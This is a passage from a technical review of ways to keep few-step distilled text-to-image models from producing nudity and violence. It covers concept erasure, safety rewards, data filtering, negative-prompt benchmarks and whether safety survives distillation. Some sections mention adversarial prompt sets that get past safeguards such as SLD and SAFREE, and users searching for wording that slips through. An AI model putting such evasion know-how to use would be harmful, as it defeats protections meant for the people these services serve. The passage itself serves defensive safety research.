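Zheng and colleagues favour the latents that DICE avoids. An edited model can still go wrong, they argue, on latents it meets during generation but never met during training. Their method, OPSD-Erase, starts from noise and runs the model being edited with an unsafe prompt $c_1$. At every latent $z$ along the way, it trains the model's next step $\mu_\theta$ to match the step that the frozen original would take from there with a safe prompt $c_2$:

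$$\tfrac12\,\big\|\mu_\theta(z, c_1) - \mu_{\text{ref}}(z, c_2)\big\|^2$$

For harmless prompts, it matches the original's step for the same prompt.

Training with a safe prompt as the target could suit distilled models well. Without external CFG, the loss compares two prompted predictions and never uses the poorly trained empty-prompt one. A four-step student also runs at only four noise levels, so training on its own runs covers all of them. If the harm in DICE's ablation came from combining latents from such runs with ESD's reversed direction, a safe-prompt target might avoid it.

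So far this is a conjecture, because Zheng and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 at 50 steps and Z-Image at 40, rather than few-step generation. On Z-Image, their method lowered the unsafe rate for I2P prompts from 10.6% to 1.1% and the GenEval score from 61.2 to 59.1. An ESD-style edit lowered the unsafe rate to 1.8% and GenEval to 54.1.

### Forgetting during distillation

A developer who has not yet distilled a model can build the exclusion into that stage. Chen, Zhang and Zhou (2024), in *Score Forgetting Distillation*, start from a method related to distribution matching that produces one-step students. It also uses a critic network, and training moves the critic's estimate for the student's images towards the teacher's. An estimate here is a score $s$, the direction in which a noisy image becomes more probable. For images that the student generates from prompt $c_2$, the loss is

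$$\mathcal{L}(c_1, c_2) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\omega_t\,\big\|s_{\text{teacher}}(z_t, c_1, t) - s_{\text{critic}}(z_t, c_2, t)\big\|^2\Big]$$

with a weight $\omega_t$ for each noise level. For content the student should keep, both prompts are the same, and this is ordinary distillation. For content it should forget, $c_2$ names that content and $c_1$ names a replacement. In one experiment $c_2$ was "brad pitt" and $c_1$ was "a middle aged man". A face detector recognised the actor in 60.6% of Stable Diffusion 1.4's images and in 2.5% of the student's.

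To remove nudity, Chen, Zhang and Zhou paired 12 kinds of people with explicit keywords to create the prompts the student should forget, and put the same keywords in the teacher's negative prompt. The student then learns guidance that already steers away from nudity. Operators normally lose the use of a negative prompt when guidance is distilled into a model, but here the student permanently keeps the effect of the teacher's.

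On I2P, an ordinary one-step student produced inappropriate images 26.9% of the time. Using the negative prompt in the teacher lowered this rate to 21.0%, and the version with the forgetting loss lowered it to 11.0%. With SLD's Medium preset, the rate for the original 50-step model was 14.1%. The student's CLIP score fell from 31.2 to 30.3.

The version that produced the 11.0% result used distillation first and forgetting afterwards, so it is closer to DICE than the method's name suggests. Chen, Zhang and Zhou compared this order with doing both at once on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes. Doing both at once produced slightly better images (an FID of 5.35 compared with 5.73), but forgetting afterwards was more than ten times as fast, which would matter to a developer who has to revise the exclusions.

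### Training with a safety reward

Erasure needs a prompt that names the unwanted content. Reinforcement learning needs only a score for finished images, but a score for fit with the prompt rewards nudity whenever the prompt asks for it. Kumar, Deria and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDiffusion-R1*, solve this by changing the prompt before scoring. They use the embeddings of HPSv2, which is built on CLIP, and take the average difference between safe and unsafe descriptions as a safety direction $u$. If a prompt embedding $p$ points away from $u$, the reward for an image embedding $x$ becomes

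$$r = x \cdot \frac{p + \alpha u}{\|p + \alpha u\|}, \qquad \alpha = 0.5$$

Suppose an embedding has two numbers, the first for a person and the second for safety. The user's prompt and a nude image both have the embedding $(0.98, -0.2)$, and a clothed image has $(0.98, 0.2)$. The nude image scores 1.00 against the original prompt, and the clothed one scores 0.92. Steering moves the prompt's embedding to about $(0.96, 0.29)$, which changes the scores to 0.88 and 1.00. Reward-guided noise optimisation could also score images against the steered prompt.

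During training, the model generates a group of images for each prompt. Images that score above the group's average become more likely, and those below it less likely. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the share of I2P images that the Q16 classifier flagged fell from 48.9% to 18.1%. The unsafe training prompts were about nudity, yet the rate for violence also fell, from 46.3% to 17.3%. GenEval rose from 42.1 to 47.8, but FID worsened from 37.4 to 52.3. Kumar and colleagues attribute the higher FID mainly to training on generated images, which differ from the photographs used for comparison.

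A training run took about 72 GPU-hours, far more than DICE's five minutes. Afterwards, the model produced very little nudity with any of nine samplers, but each ran for 50 steps. Moving the method to a one-step student would require a different training algorithm, because this one assigns probabilities to the random steps between noise and image. Wang and colleagues' reward-weighted distillation works on one-step models and could use the steered reward instead.

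### Filtering the training data

Developers can intervene earliest by keeping unsafe images out of the training set. Friedrich, who works at Black Forest Labs, and colleagues from other institutions tested how much this helps by training the same 1.2-billion-parameter model from scratch on different mixtures of training data. They gave each trained version 10,000 prompts, 9,000 of them meant to elicit unsafe content.

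| Unsafe images in training | Unsafe images generated |
|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 5% | 25.5% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% |

The proportion of unsafe images mattered more than their number. When 96,000 unsafe images made up 9.6% of a set of one million, the model's unsafe rate was 26.2%, compared with 20.6% when the same images made up 1.2% of eight million. Filtering did not measurably reduce quality, and it reduced nudity and sexual content most reliably. Every model's unsafe rate was about 1% on the 1,000 harmless prompts.

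The first row of the table matters most to the case for later training. A model that had seen no image labelled unsafe still produced unsafe images for a sixth of the prompts. Unsafe images that the labelling missed explain little of this, because the rate was still 13.6% when Friedrich and colleagues kept only images that four separate classifiers all judged safe. Their images were AI-generated, and filtered real photographs gave a higher rate of 23.1%. They suspect that the model assembles unsafe scenes from individually harmless parts. Replacing the text encoder with SafeCLIP, which was trained to suppress unsafe meanings, lowered the rate to 9.6%.

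Later training can also undo some of the benefit. When Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned the first row's model on attractive images that all four classifiers labeled safe, its unsafe rate rose from 16.6% to 25.3%. They did not test distillation, which is also further training.

### Mitigations in FLUX.2

Black Forest Labs combined filtering with later training for FLUX.2, including the four-step klein models. Its *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) describes several rounds of fine-tuning against sexual images of children and non-consensual intimate images. The company Cinder tested the models before, during and after fine-tuning and distillation, using nearly 4,000 prompts in total. In some attacks Cinder asked for the content directly, and in others it tried to assemble the content from harmless features or to undress a person in an uploaded photograph. Human labellers judged the results.

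The mitigations after pre-training reduced successful attacks by 77% to 98% compared with earlier checkpoints. The klein models, which Black Forest Labs expects most people to run on their own computers, had the fewest successful attacks. This is the best evidence that safety training can be built into the weights of a released few-step model. It relies on human judgements, so it avoids the disagreement between detectors that complicates DICE's results.

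Black Forest Labs gives no recipe for the fine-tuning and does not separate its effect from that of distillation, so it is harder to say what worked. The klein models are also much smaller than FLUX.2 dev, which has 32 billion parameters, and some attacks may fail simply because a smaller model is less capable. The evaluation did not measure resistance to fine-tuning or LoRA adapters, though the company expects its mitigations to make such changes harder. It also covered only two kinds of content, both of which practically every operator wants to exclude, and did not cover ordinary nudity or gore.

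### One run for each exclusion

An operator can add a phrase to a negative prompt in seconds, while erasing another concept requires a training run and new tests. With DICE, that run takes little compute. An operator could also keep the LoRA corrections as separate files and load a different one for each service. Ziv and Sharif erased nudity and violence separately, so it is unclear whether two corrections work together.

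Erasing many concepts at once does more damage to the model's general ability. When Zheng and colleagues erased all seven I2P categories from Z-Image, OPSD-Erase lowered the unsafe rate from 12.2% to 4.1%, and the GenEval score fell from 61.2 to 55.2. The ESD-style edit lowered the unsafe rate further, to 1.3%, but its GenEval score fell to 14.5. A model that can no longer draw what people ask for will also draw little that is unsafe, so an unsafe rate is hard to interpret without a quality score. *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) also uses a model's own runs to erase several concepts from flow-matching models.

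### Adding guidance to an erased model

A developer could erase the worst content from the model and leave the rest to the operator's guidance. In *Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Shin, Na and colleagues (2025) found that erasure and guidance can work badly together when they target the same content. They used DUO to fine-tune Stable Diffusion 1.4 on pairs of safe and unsafe images, then added SLD or SAFREE during generation. The table shows the share of 95 explicit prompts that produced an image without detectable nudity.

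| Strength of DUO | DUO alone | With SLD | With SAFREE | With SLD and a learned embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest | 90% | 95% | 94% | 100% |
| Strong | 93% | 94% | 84% | 98% |
| Moderate | 72% | 72% | 68% | 99% |
| Weakest | 44% | 48% | 57% | 94% |

SLD added little, and SAFREE sometimes made the model less safe. Shin, Na and colleagues explain that an erased model no longer responds normally to words such as "nudity", so those words can no longer be used to set the direction of guidance. The earlier ESD example suggests that guidance could even backfire. After erasure, the prediction for "nudity" is −0.4 and the empty-prompt prediction is still about 0, so SLD would subtract −0.4, which pushes the image 0.4 back towards nudity.

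The paper's title overstates its results on violence. With the weakest version of DUO, SLD raised the share of safe images from 19% to 58%, and SAFREE to 57%. Guidance seems to help less mainly where erasure has already changed how the model responds to the words. Operators should have less trouble using a negative prompt for something the developer did not erase, though Shin, Na and colleagues did not test this.

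Their remedy, shown in the last column, is to search for an embedding that still makes the erased model produce nudity, and to give it to SLD in place of the words. This worked well even with the weakest version of DUO. The search takes about 15 minutes per model and needs a set of explicit images. The resulting pictures also differ more from the original model's. All of these tests used 50 steps with CFG. On a few-step student, SLD would still depend on an unreliable empty-prompt prediction, which a better embedding for the unsafe content would not fix.

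## Whether removing an object on request predicts removing harmful content

An operator who relies on a negative prompt for safety needs it to work when the user wants the excluded content. Chen and colleagues call negative guidance "crucial for content safety", and Guo and Du mention moderation as a use. The published removal tests, however, targeted bicycle wheels, apples and beards. Supporters of runtime control can cite these as evidence that an operator could exclude nudity in the same way, while supporters of safety training can doubt that the results carry over. The results also vary widely. NASA removed the unwanted feature from 100% of images in one test and 6% of videos in another.

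### The removal tests

Nguyen and colleagues wrote a small set of prompt pairs, such as "A photo of a person" with "male" as the negative prompt, and generated 100 images per model. The table shows the share of images without the unwanted feature. SDXL-LCM and SDXL-DMD2 are few-step models distilled from SDXL.

| Model | Steps | No guidance | CFG | NASA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 schnell | 4 | 23% | 30% | 100% |
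| FLUX.1 schnell | 1 | 44% | 0% | 99% |
| SDXL-LCM | 4 | 43% | 14% | 97% |
| SDXL-DMD2 | 4 | 27% | 25% | 100% |
| SDXL-DMD2 | 1 | 25% | 0% | 100% |

Classifier-free guidance (CFG) did worse than no guidance in four of the five rows, probably because it blends in features from the negative prompt's picture. Nguyen and colleagues do not say who or what judged the images. They also give no quality scores, so a picture too broken to show a man would count as a success.

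Guo and Du built a harder test, NegGenBench. They had a language model write 200 prompt pairs in which the negative prompt names an essential part of the subject, such as the wheels of a bicycle. The positive prompt sometimes hints that the part is missing, with words like "empty" or "exposed". They generated two images per prompt, using SD3.5 Large Turbo for the few-step methods. A vision-language model, Llama 4 Maverick, judged the results.

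| Method | Unwanted part absent | Main subject present | Quality (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 19.5% | 99.0% | 0.968 |
| NAG, original settings | 22.0% | 99.3% | 0.968 |
| NAG, retuned | 32.0% | 97.5% | 0.901 |
| NASA | 38.0% | 97.0% | 0.867 |
| VSF, quality settings | 42.0% | 98.0% | 0.986 |
| VSF, strong settings | 54.5% | 87.0% | 0.952 |
| CFG, 28 steps | 30.0% | 100% | 0.956 |

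NASA's 38% came with visibly damaged images, by Guo and Du's reading of the quality scale. VSF removed the part more often than CFG did on a model with many steps. The task is possible, since GPT-4o did it 70.5% of the time when the request ended with "but with no" and the name of the part. Generating the image and then removing the part with an editing model worked 48.8% of the time, but took 55 seconds, compared with three for VSF.

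Guo and Du also labelled 20 images per method by hand. The part was absent from 55% of the images with VSF's quality settings, 25% with retuned NAG, 15% with NASA and 10% with the original NAG. Each image accounts for five percentage points, so only VSF's lead is large enough to be meaningful.

In NegElement-1K, a benchmark by He and colleagues, the positive prompt names the object that the negative prompt excludes. For example, one positive prompt describes a wooden table with a plate, a glass of water and a red apple, and the negative prompt is "red apple, apple". A script produced 1,000 such cases in ten categories, from kitchen scenes to logos. The table gives the results for the video model Wan 2.1. The last column also requires the other listed objects to remain and the scene to be coherent.

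| Version of Wan | Steps | Object absent | Object absent, scene intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher with CFG | 50 | 8.6% | 8.4% |
| Student with NASA | 4 | 6.2% | 5.9% |
| Student with NAG | 4 | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Student with VSF | 4 | 20.0% | 18.8% |
| PP-CFG student | 4 | 21.2% | 20.4% |

The teacher and the PP-CFG student each left out the object in 2.2% of videos when the negative prompt did not name it. If the plain student starts from a similar rate, NASA raised it by about four percentage points and NAG by about one. PP-CFG removed 202 objects that had been visible under the generic prompt, and the rest of the scene remained in 194 of those videos.

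He and colleagues ran the same cases on the image generator Qwen-Image, where the object was absent from 12.1% of PP-CFG's images and 7.4% of the teacher's. This is weaker evidence than the video result because the teacher ran for eight steps instead of its usual 50, and PP-CFG's image version barely subtracts the negative prompt. He and colleagues also don't report how often the object was absent with a generic negative prompt, so in some of the 12.1% the student may have failed to draw it for some other reason.

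### Why NASA scores 100% in one test and 6% in another

The most obvious difference is whether the positive and negative prompts conflict. "A photo of a person" leaves the person's sex open, and without any guidance, roughly a quarter to almost half of the models' images already lacked the unwanted feature, so NASA only had to make a common result more common. In NegElement-1K, the positive prompt steers the model towards the apple at every layer while the negative prompt steers it away.

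Conflict cannot be the whole explanation, though. He and colleagues also ran PP-CFG on the NegGenBench prompts, which do not explicitly require the unwanted part. Naming the part in the negative prompt raised the number of successful videos from 40 to 47 out of 200, a gain of 3.5 points. On NegElement-1K, where the prompts do conflict, the gain was 19 points. A likely reason is that pictures of tables without apples are common in the training data, while pictures of bicycles without wheels are rare or absent. Removal therefore seems to depend both on what the user asked for and on whether the model can generate a plausible picture without the object. Nguyen and colleagues' example about a person's sex has neither problem.

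Scores also depend on the judge. The judge used by He and colleagues was instructed to answer "present" when in doubt and to count a similar-looking replacement as the object. A video failed if the object appeared in any of eight sampled frames. Guo and Du's Llama judge was more lenient. Guo and Du later fine-tuned another model on images they had labelled themselves and used it to rescore the NegGenBench images. NASA's removal rate fell from 38.0% to 22.4%, retuned NAG's from 32.0% to 16.8%, and VSF's with quality settings from 42.0% to 33.0%. The ranking stayed the same. Changing the judge can thus cut a method's score by nearly half, but this is much smaller than the gap between 100% and 6%.

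Some of that gap may come from tuning. He et al. used published settings for the three training-free methods without adjusting them to their video student. NASA applied the same subtraction as PP-CFG at half the strength. But the PP-CFG student was also trained with the subtraction, so it's unclear how much a higher strength alone would help NASA. On NegGenBench, retuning raised NAG's removal rate by ten points.

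NASA also ran on a different model in each of the three tests. A different group ran each test, and each group's own method beat the other few-step methods it tested. A method's results in a competitor's test deserve more weight. The best example is VSF's 20.0% on NegElement-1K, which also fits what the formulas predict when the two prompts overlap.

### From an apple to a nude

A user who asks for a nude on a service that excludes nudity creates the same conflict as the apple prompt. NegElement-1K is therefore a better guide to safety than Nguyen and colleagues' test, and even the best methods fail on it about four times out of five.

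That may be too pessimistic for nudity. People wear clothes in most pictures, so the model has a plausible alternative to generate, as it does when the negative prompt is "male". He et al. show cases in which the model replaced the floor lamp or paper cup with something else, which their judge can count as a failure, but a safety operator would accept a swimsuit in place of nudity. Plain negative prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.4 more than halved the share of I2P images that were flagged, though few I2P prompts ask for anything explicit.

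Harmful content is also harder to exclude than a single object such as a red apple. Nudity, for example, covers many body parts, poses and art styles, and a user can describe it without using any word on the operator's list. Some users will also search for wording that gets through. *Decoupled Safety Control* (2026) reports that Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) and SAFREE remain vulnerable to two sets of adversarial nudity prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model that takes many steps and has working CFG. Blocking such prompts is unlikely to be easier on a few-step model.

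There is some evidence that attention-space methods can remove broad concepts. In one of a handful of example images, Guo and Du asked for *Starry Night* with the artist's style in the negative prompt, and VSF produced a generic night sky with none of van Gogh's style.

Guo and Du also put the same object in the positive and negative prompts to make abstract art. With "apple" in both, VSF produced an abstract, half-cancelled apple. A half-cancelled nude might no longer trigger a detector but still be recognisable to a person, so a test on nudity would need human judges for at least some of the images.

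### Repeated tries

Removal tests report an average over images, but a user who gets a safe image can try again. Suppose a safeguard fails on 20% of images and each failure is independent of the others. The chance of at least one unsafe image in five is

$$1 - (1 - 0.2)^5 = 0.67$$

To keep the chance of at least one failure in five attempts to 1%, the safeguard could fail on only 0.2% of images. On NegElement-1K, PP-CFG left the object it was meant to remove in 79% of videos. At that rate, at least one of five attempts would almost certainly fail.

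If a method succeeds on all of 100 independent images, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, five tries would have a 14% chance of producing at least one unsafe image.

Real failures are not independent, because some prompts are much riskier than others. When Ziv and Sharif tested five images per prompt, the unprotected SD3.5 Large Turbo produced nudity in at least one of the five for 58.7% of prompts. Based on the rate for single images, the figure would have been 86% if failures were independent. After DICE, the measured figure was 12.3%, compared with 15% if failures were independent.

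Few-step models may also produce less varied images, which is why Ziv and Sharif used several. If so, retrying a prompt with new noise would change the image less than it does on the teacher. That lowers the average risk over many prompts, but it doesn't help against a determined user, because a prompt that gets past the safeguard once will probably keep working.

### Tests on nudity and violence

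A limited search found no test of NASA, NAG or VSF on nudity or violence prompts, and He and colleagues did not test PP-CFG on them. *Concept Removal Guidance* (2026) applies a form of negative guidance to nudity, but its examples come from Stable Diffusion 1.4, SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3, none of which is a few-step model.

The closest evidence comes from *Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing* (Choi and Yoon, 2026), which compared other safeguards on two models. One is FLUX.1-lite, a smaller version of FLUX, run at eight steps. The other is a four-step student of FLUX, a MeanFlow model that predicts the average velocity over a whole step instead of the velocity at its start. The table shows the unsafe rate on Ring-A-Bell's adversarial prompts, measured with NudeNet for nudity and Q16 for violence.

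| Safeguard | Nudity, 8 steps | Violence, 8 steps | Nudity, 4 steps | Violence, 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.6% | 82.4% | 70.9% | 80.8% |
| Safety-Guided Flow | 72.2% | 88.4% | 65.8% | 76.0% |
| Safe Text embedding Guidance (STG) | 65.8% | 48.8% | 67.1% | 76.0% |
| Differential Vector Erasure (DVE) | 29.1% | 17.6% | 57.0% | 68.8% |
| ESD (changes the weights) | 59.5% | 35.2% | 67.1% | 48.4% |
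| VESFlow | 26.6% | 42.8% | 15.2% | 49.6% |

DVE is probably the method most similar to a negative prompt, because it steers the image from the unwanted concept towards a safe substitute. It removed more than half of the nudity in the eight-step model but only a fifth in the four-step model. The two models also differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fewer steps.

VESFlow, Choi and Yoon's own method, uses a detector. At each step, it takes the guess at the finished image, $\hat x_0$, and obtains from the detector a probability $g$ that the image is unsafe. It then changes the velocity:

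$$v \leftarrow v + \lambda\,\frac{\sigma_t}{1-\sigma_t}\cdot\frac{\nabla g(\hat x_0)}{1-g(\hat x_0)}$$

The correction is strongest at high noise and when the image looks unsafe, and it nearly vanishes when the image looks safe. The first fraction would be infinite on pure noise, so Choi and Yoon cap it. Skipping the first step instead left nudity in 26.6% of the four-step model's images, compared with 15.2% with the cap.

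VESFlow's result suggests that a short run does not by itself prevent the removal of nudity. Its correction comes from a detector applied to the picture, so it does not cancel out when the user's prompt resembles the operator's list. Choi and Yoon guided the images with one nudity detector and evaluated them with another, which makes the result more credible. But the 15.2% failure rate is still high. If failures were independent, the chance of getting at least one unsafe image in five tries would be 56%.

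The table also gives a reason to doubt that success in removing one kind of content predicts success with another. On the four-step model, VESFlow removed 79% of the nudity but only 39% of the violence. On the eight-step model, STG removed none of the nudity but 41% of the violence. Some of VESFlow's difference comes from tuning, since Choi and Yoon set its strength on nudity and reused that setting for violence. They also used a different detector for each kind of content. Still, a method's success with nudity may be a poor guide to its success with violence, and its success with apples is unlikely to be a better guide.

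### An experiment that would settle the question

An experimenter would need to test object removal and nudity removal on the same few-step model with the same settings. SD3.5 Large Turbo would suit this, because Guo and Du have already run NASA, NAG and VSF on it and its undistilled teacher is public. The prompts could be matched pairs, such as a woman on a beach with a red umbrella and a nude woman on the same beach. The negative prompt would name the umbrella in one case and nudity in the other. Adding a third prompt that mentions neither the umbrella nor nudity would show how much the conflict between the positive and negative prompts matters.

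The experimenter should run each method at perhaps ten strengths, excluding those that damage harmless images. If the settings that remove the most umbrellas also remove the most nudity, object tests could be an easier substitute for testing on explicit content. They would still not measure the unsafe rate itself, which would also require adversarial prompts, such as the five sets used in *Test-Time Scaling for Safe Text-Guided Image Generation via Intermediate Clean Estimates* (2026), which include I2P, P4D and Ring-A-Bell.

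The detector's threshold has to be the same throughout. Ziv and Sharif count NudeNet detections above 0.2, *Test-Time Scaling for Safe Text-Guided Image Generation via Intermediate Clean Estimates* uses 0.5, and Choi and Yoon use 0.6, so the same images could get three different unsafe rates. A second detector and human judges would catch images that NudeNet misses. The test would also have to be large, because showing that a safeguard fails on fewer than 0.2% of images takes about 1,500 independent images with no failures, and more if several come from the same prompt. Running DICE on the same prompts would show how the best negative prompt compares with safety training.

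## Whether a teacher model's safety survives distillation

A developer may want to distil one model into several fast students. If the students keep their teacher's safety, the developer can train the exclusions once, in the teacher. Otherwise, each student needs its own tests and probably more training. Anyone who favours training safety into the weights therefore has to know whether to train the teacher or each student.

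### Teachers and students on the same prompts

Ziv and Sharif gave each model the same 1,000 explicit prompts from NSFW-56k and generated five images per prompt. Every model ran at its recommended settings, so the teachers took 28 or 50 steps and the students took four. To test for violence, they used prompts from the T2I-RiskyPrompt benchmark and classified the images with Q16. The table shows unsafe rates without any added safeguard.

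| Model | NudeNet | NudeNet, any of five | Safety checker | Safety checker, any of five | Violence (Q16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5 Large (teacher) | 24.3% | 52.4% | 54.2% | 81.5% | 62.3% |
| SD3.5 Large Turbo (student) | 32.3% | 58.7% | 66.5% | 86.7% | 56.4% |
| FLUX.1 dev (teacher) | 25.6% | 55.7% | 61.1% | 85.7% | 54.6% |
| FLUX SCFM (student) | 32.8% | 63.9% | 70.7% | 90.2% | 59.7% |
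| FLUX.1 schnell (teacher unknown) | 23.5% | 51.9% | 56.2% | 80.2% | 59.7% |

Both students were less safe than their teachers on nudity by every measure. The NudeNet rate was 8.0 points higher for the student in the SD3.5 pair and 7.2 points higher in the FLUX pair, relative increases of 33% and 28%. These differences are unlikely to be due to chance, since both would exceed three standard errors even if the five images for a prompt carried no more information than one.

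The safety checker's underlying scores shifted too. For each image from SD3.5 Large and Turbo, Ziv and Sharif recorded its highest similarity to any of the checker's unsafe concepts. Turbo produced 77% of the images that scored above 0.25, whereas two equally safe models would have produced about half each.

The share of prompts that gave nudity in at least one of five images rose less in relative terms, by 12% and 15%. Among those prompts, an average of 2.3 of the five SD3.5 Large images contained nudity, compared with 2.8 for Turbo. The average was 2.3 for the FLUX teacher and 2.6 for its student. The students therefore produce nudity for somewhat more prompts, and in more of the images for each of those prompts.

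A loss of variety could explain the greater consistency. In *Distilling Diversity and Control in Diffusion Models*, Gandikota and Bau (2025) generated 100 images for each of five prompts. The average distance between images from the same prompt, a measure of how much they differed, was 0.337 for SDXL and 0.264 for a distilled version. If a student's typical image for a prompt is a nude and its outputs vary little, it will produce a nude nearly every time.

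On violence, FLUX SCFM was less safe than its teacher, but Turbo was 5.9 points safer than SD3.5 Large. Distillation doesn't seem to increase every kind of unsafe content.

Nobody can tell whether FLUX.1 schnell gained or lost safety in distillation without knowing its teacher's unsafe rate, and that teacher is undisclosed. Schnell looks like a counterexample on nudity because all four of its rates are lower than FLUX.1 dev's, but dev may not be its teacher. Dev was distilled from FLUX.1 pro, and schnell could have been too.

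### What else differs between teacher and student

The models in each pair differed in more than distillation. Ziv and Sharif ran FLUX SCFM at a guidance scale of 5 and FLUX.1 dev at 3.5. With an explicit prompt, stronger guidance pushes the image harder towards the nudity the prompt describes, so some of the 7.2 points may come from guidance. Running FLUX.1 dev at 5 as well could test this. The same test is harder for the SD3.5 pair because the guidance scale distilled into Turbo is undisclosed.

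The students are not simply better at following prompts in general. On harmless prompts, both scored lower than their teachers on HPSv2, which takes the prompt into account. Turbo scored 28.74 and its teacher, SD3.5 Large, 29.05, while FLUX SCFM scored 27.81 and its teacher, FLUX.1 dev, 29.38.

Explicit training images are also unlikely to have caused the student's higher nudity rate in the FLUX pair. Ziv and Sharif distilled FLUX SCFM on LAION-Pop, a collection of web images, and left out any image with an NSFW score of 0.2 or more. Further training on harmless pictures can evidently make a model less safe, as in Friedrich and colleagues' fine-tuning test.

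### SDXL and its students

In *T2ISafety*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) independently checked a third family of models. They tested more than a dozen image generators, including SDXL and two of its students, on 1,787 prompts for harmful content. They judged the images with ImageGuard, a vision-language model they had fine-tuned on human labels. The table converts their safety rates into unsafe rates. They used separate prompts to test whether the models would generate images of public figures, which they treated as a privacy issue.

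| Content | SDXL | SDXL Turbo | SDXL-Lightning |
|---|---|---|---|
| All harmful content | 17.4% | 48.9% | 38.3% |
| Sexual | 21.8% | 49.8% | 40.8% |
| Violence | 17.5% | 53.3% | 39.3% |
| Illegal activity | 6.4% | 44.6% | 32.8% |
| Public figures | 37.9% | 51.4% | 50.8% |

These gaps are far larger than the ones Ziv and Sharif found, and they include violence. The direction of change is the same, even though the research group, prompts and judge were different.

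The size of the gaps is less certain. Li, Shi and colleagues did not set out to compare teachers with students, and they don't discuss how step counts or guidance might affect the results. SDXL was also by far the safest model they tested, with the next best at 35.8%, so something particular to SDXL or its settings may have widened the difference. Turbo's rates for the six kinds of harmful content average 41.6%, not the published 48.9%, but both students were less safe than SDXL in all six, so SDXL ranks as safer whichever figure is right.

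Patel, Fang and colleagues (2026) likewise write in *Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* that few-step models "inherit (and sometimes amplify) unsafe capabilities". "Sometimes" seems accurate, since Turbo's rate for violence was lower.

### The same model with fewer steps

Ziv and Sharif also tested the effect of step count alone by running the full-step models for only 16 steps, which still gives coherent images. They repeated the test on versions of the models from which they had erased nudity.

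| Model | Steps | NudeNet | NudeNet, any of five | Safety checker | Safety checker, any of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5 Large | 28 → 16 | 24.3% → 24.9% | 52.4% → 53.9% | 54.2% → 55.7% | 81.5% → 83.7% |
| FLUX.1 dev | 50 → 16 | 25.6% → 28.1% | 55.7% → 58.9% | 61.1% → 61.2% | 85.7% → 84.2% |
| SD3.5 Large after ESD | 28 → 16 | 8.2% → 8.6% | 26.5% → 28.5% | 38.9% → 40.7% | 71.9% → 71.4% |
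| FLUX.1 dev after EraseAnything | 50 → 16 | 8.2% → 10.0% | 25.5% → 30.8% | 45.5% → 48.6% | 76.3% → 78.2% |

Fourteen of the 16 figures rose. The two that fell were any-of-five rates from the safety checker, down 1.5 points for FLUX.1 dev and 0.5 points for the erased SD3.5 Large. Most of the increases are small, and the 0.6-point rise on SD3.5 Large could easily be chance. The average relative increase in the NudeNet rate was about 10%. The largest relative increase, 23%, was on the erased FLUX.1 dev. Violence also rose slightly, from 62.3% to 64.2% on SD3.5 Large and from 54.6% to 55.5% on FLUX.1 dev.

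In a separate test with a single erotic prompt, Ziv and Sharif generated 200 images at each step count, reusing the same starting noise across step counts. Cutting FLUX.1 dev from 50 steps to eight raised the images' average CLIP similarity to "nudity" from 0.239 to 0.261. Because the test used one prompt and measured average similarity, it doesn't show how general the increase is or how many more images a detector would flag.

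Cutting the teachers to 16 steps reproduces 0.6 points of the 8.0-point gap between SD3.5 Large and Turbo, and 2.5 points of the 7.2-point gap between FLUX.1 dev and FLUX SCFM. But the students take only four steps, and the effect of cutting steps may grow below 16. Running the teachers for four steps would not settle this, because their images would be too incoherent for a fair comparison.

The increase after erasure is probably the most useful result for an operator. An operator who tests an erased model at 50 steps and then runs it at 16 to save computation is running a less safe model than they tested. On FLUX.1 dev, the share of prompts that produced nudity in at least one of five images rose from about a quarter to nearly a third.

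### Erasing nudity at three different points

The undefended teachers produce nudity in about a quarter of their images for explicit prompts, so comparing them with their students shows only what happens to whatever restraint they happened to have. A developer would want to know whether deliberate safety training survives. Ziv and Sharif tested this with EraseAnything, whose LoRA correction, or adapter, stays separate from the model's own weights. A developer can apply it at three points:

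| Point of erasure | What the developer needs | Students tested |
|---|---|---|
| In the teacher, before distillation | The teacher's weights and a new distillation run for each exclusion | FLUX SCFM |
| In the student, after distillation | Only the student's weights | FLUX SCFM, SD3.5 Large Turbo |
| In an adapter trained on the teacher, then loaded onto the student | The teacher's weights, a student with the same architecture, and an erasure method that uses adapters | FLUX SCFM, SD3.5 Large Turbo |

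None of these made a student as safe as the erased teacher. The transferred adapter came closest. On FLUX SCFM, its nudity rate was between the erased teacher's 8.2% and the directly erased student's 16.3%. On Turbo, it was between 14.8% and 29.9%. These results apply to erasure methods that predate DICE, which brought both students' nudity below that of their erased teachers, as measured by NudeNet.

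Erasing content from the teacher before distillation is the most direct test of whether trained safety survives, and some of the safety was lost. The test covers only one erasure method, one kind of content and one student. It also used SCFM, a mild form of distillation that trains an adapter on top of the teacher's weights. Ziv and Sharif left out the SD3.5 pair because adversarial distillation takes too much computation, so the effect on safety of the harsher training used for most released few-step models is unknown.

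The training images may partly explain the loss of safety. Distillation makes the student match the teacher only on the examples in the training set. If nudity has been filtered out of those examples, the student is rarely trained on the erased teacher's response to explicit prompts, so little in the training preserves that response. A developer could add explicit prompts to the distillation set, with the erased teacher's harmless predictions as targets.

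Chen, Zhang and Zhou's Score Forgetting Distillation provides some indirect evidence that a teacher's safety can survive distillation. A negative prompt made the teacher safer, and part of that effect carried over to the one-step student, but training the student on explicit prompts made it much safer still.

### Erasure can also be too strong

Erasing unwanted content directly from a student model doesn't always leave too much of it behind. Patel and colleagues tried to remove particular actors from a latent consistency model, and measured how often its images showed those actors recognisably and how often they showed other people correctly.

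| Method, with Angelina Jolie as the target | Target recognised | Other people recognised |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.7% | 69.1% |
| ESD, three versions | 0% | 2.7% to 26.2% |
| UCE | 0% | 18.0% |
| SAFREE | 1.6% | 43.0% |
| CePU, medium setting | 4.7% | 43.4% |
| CePU, mildest setting | 18.8% | 49.6% |

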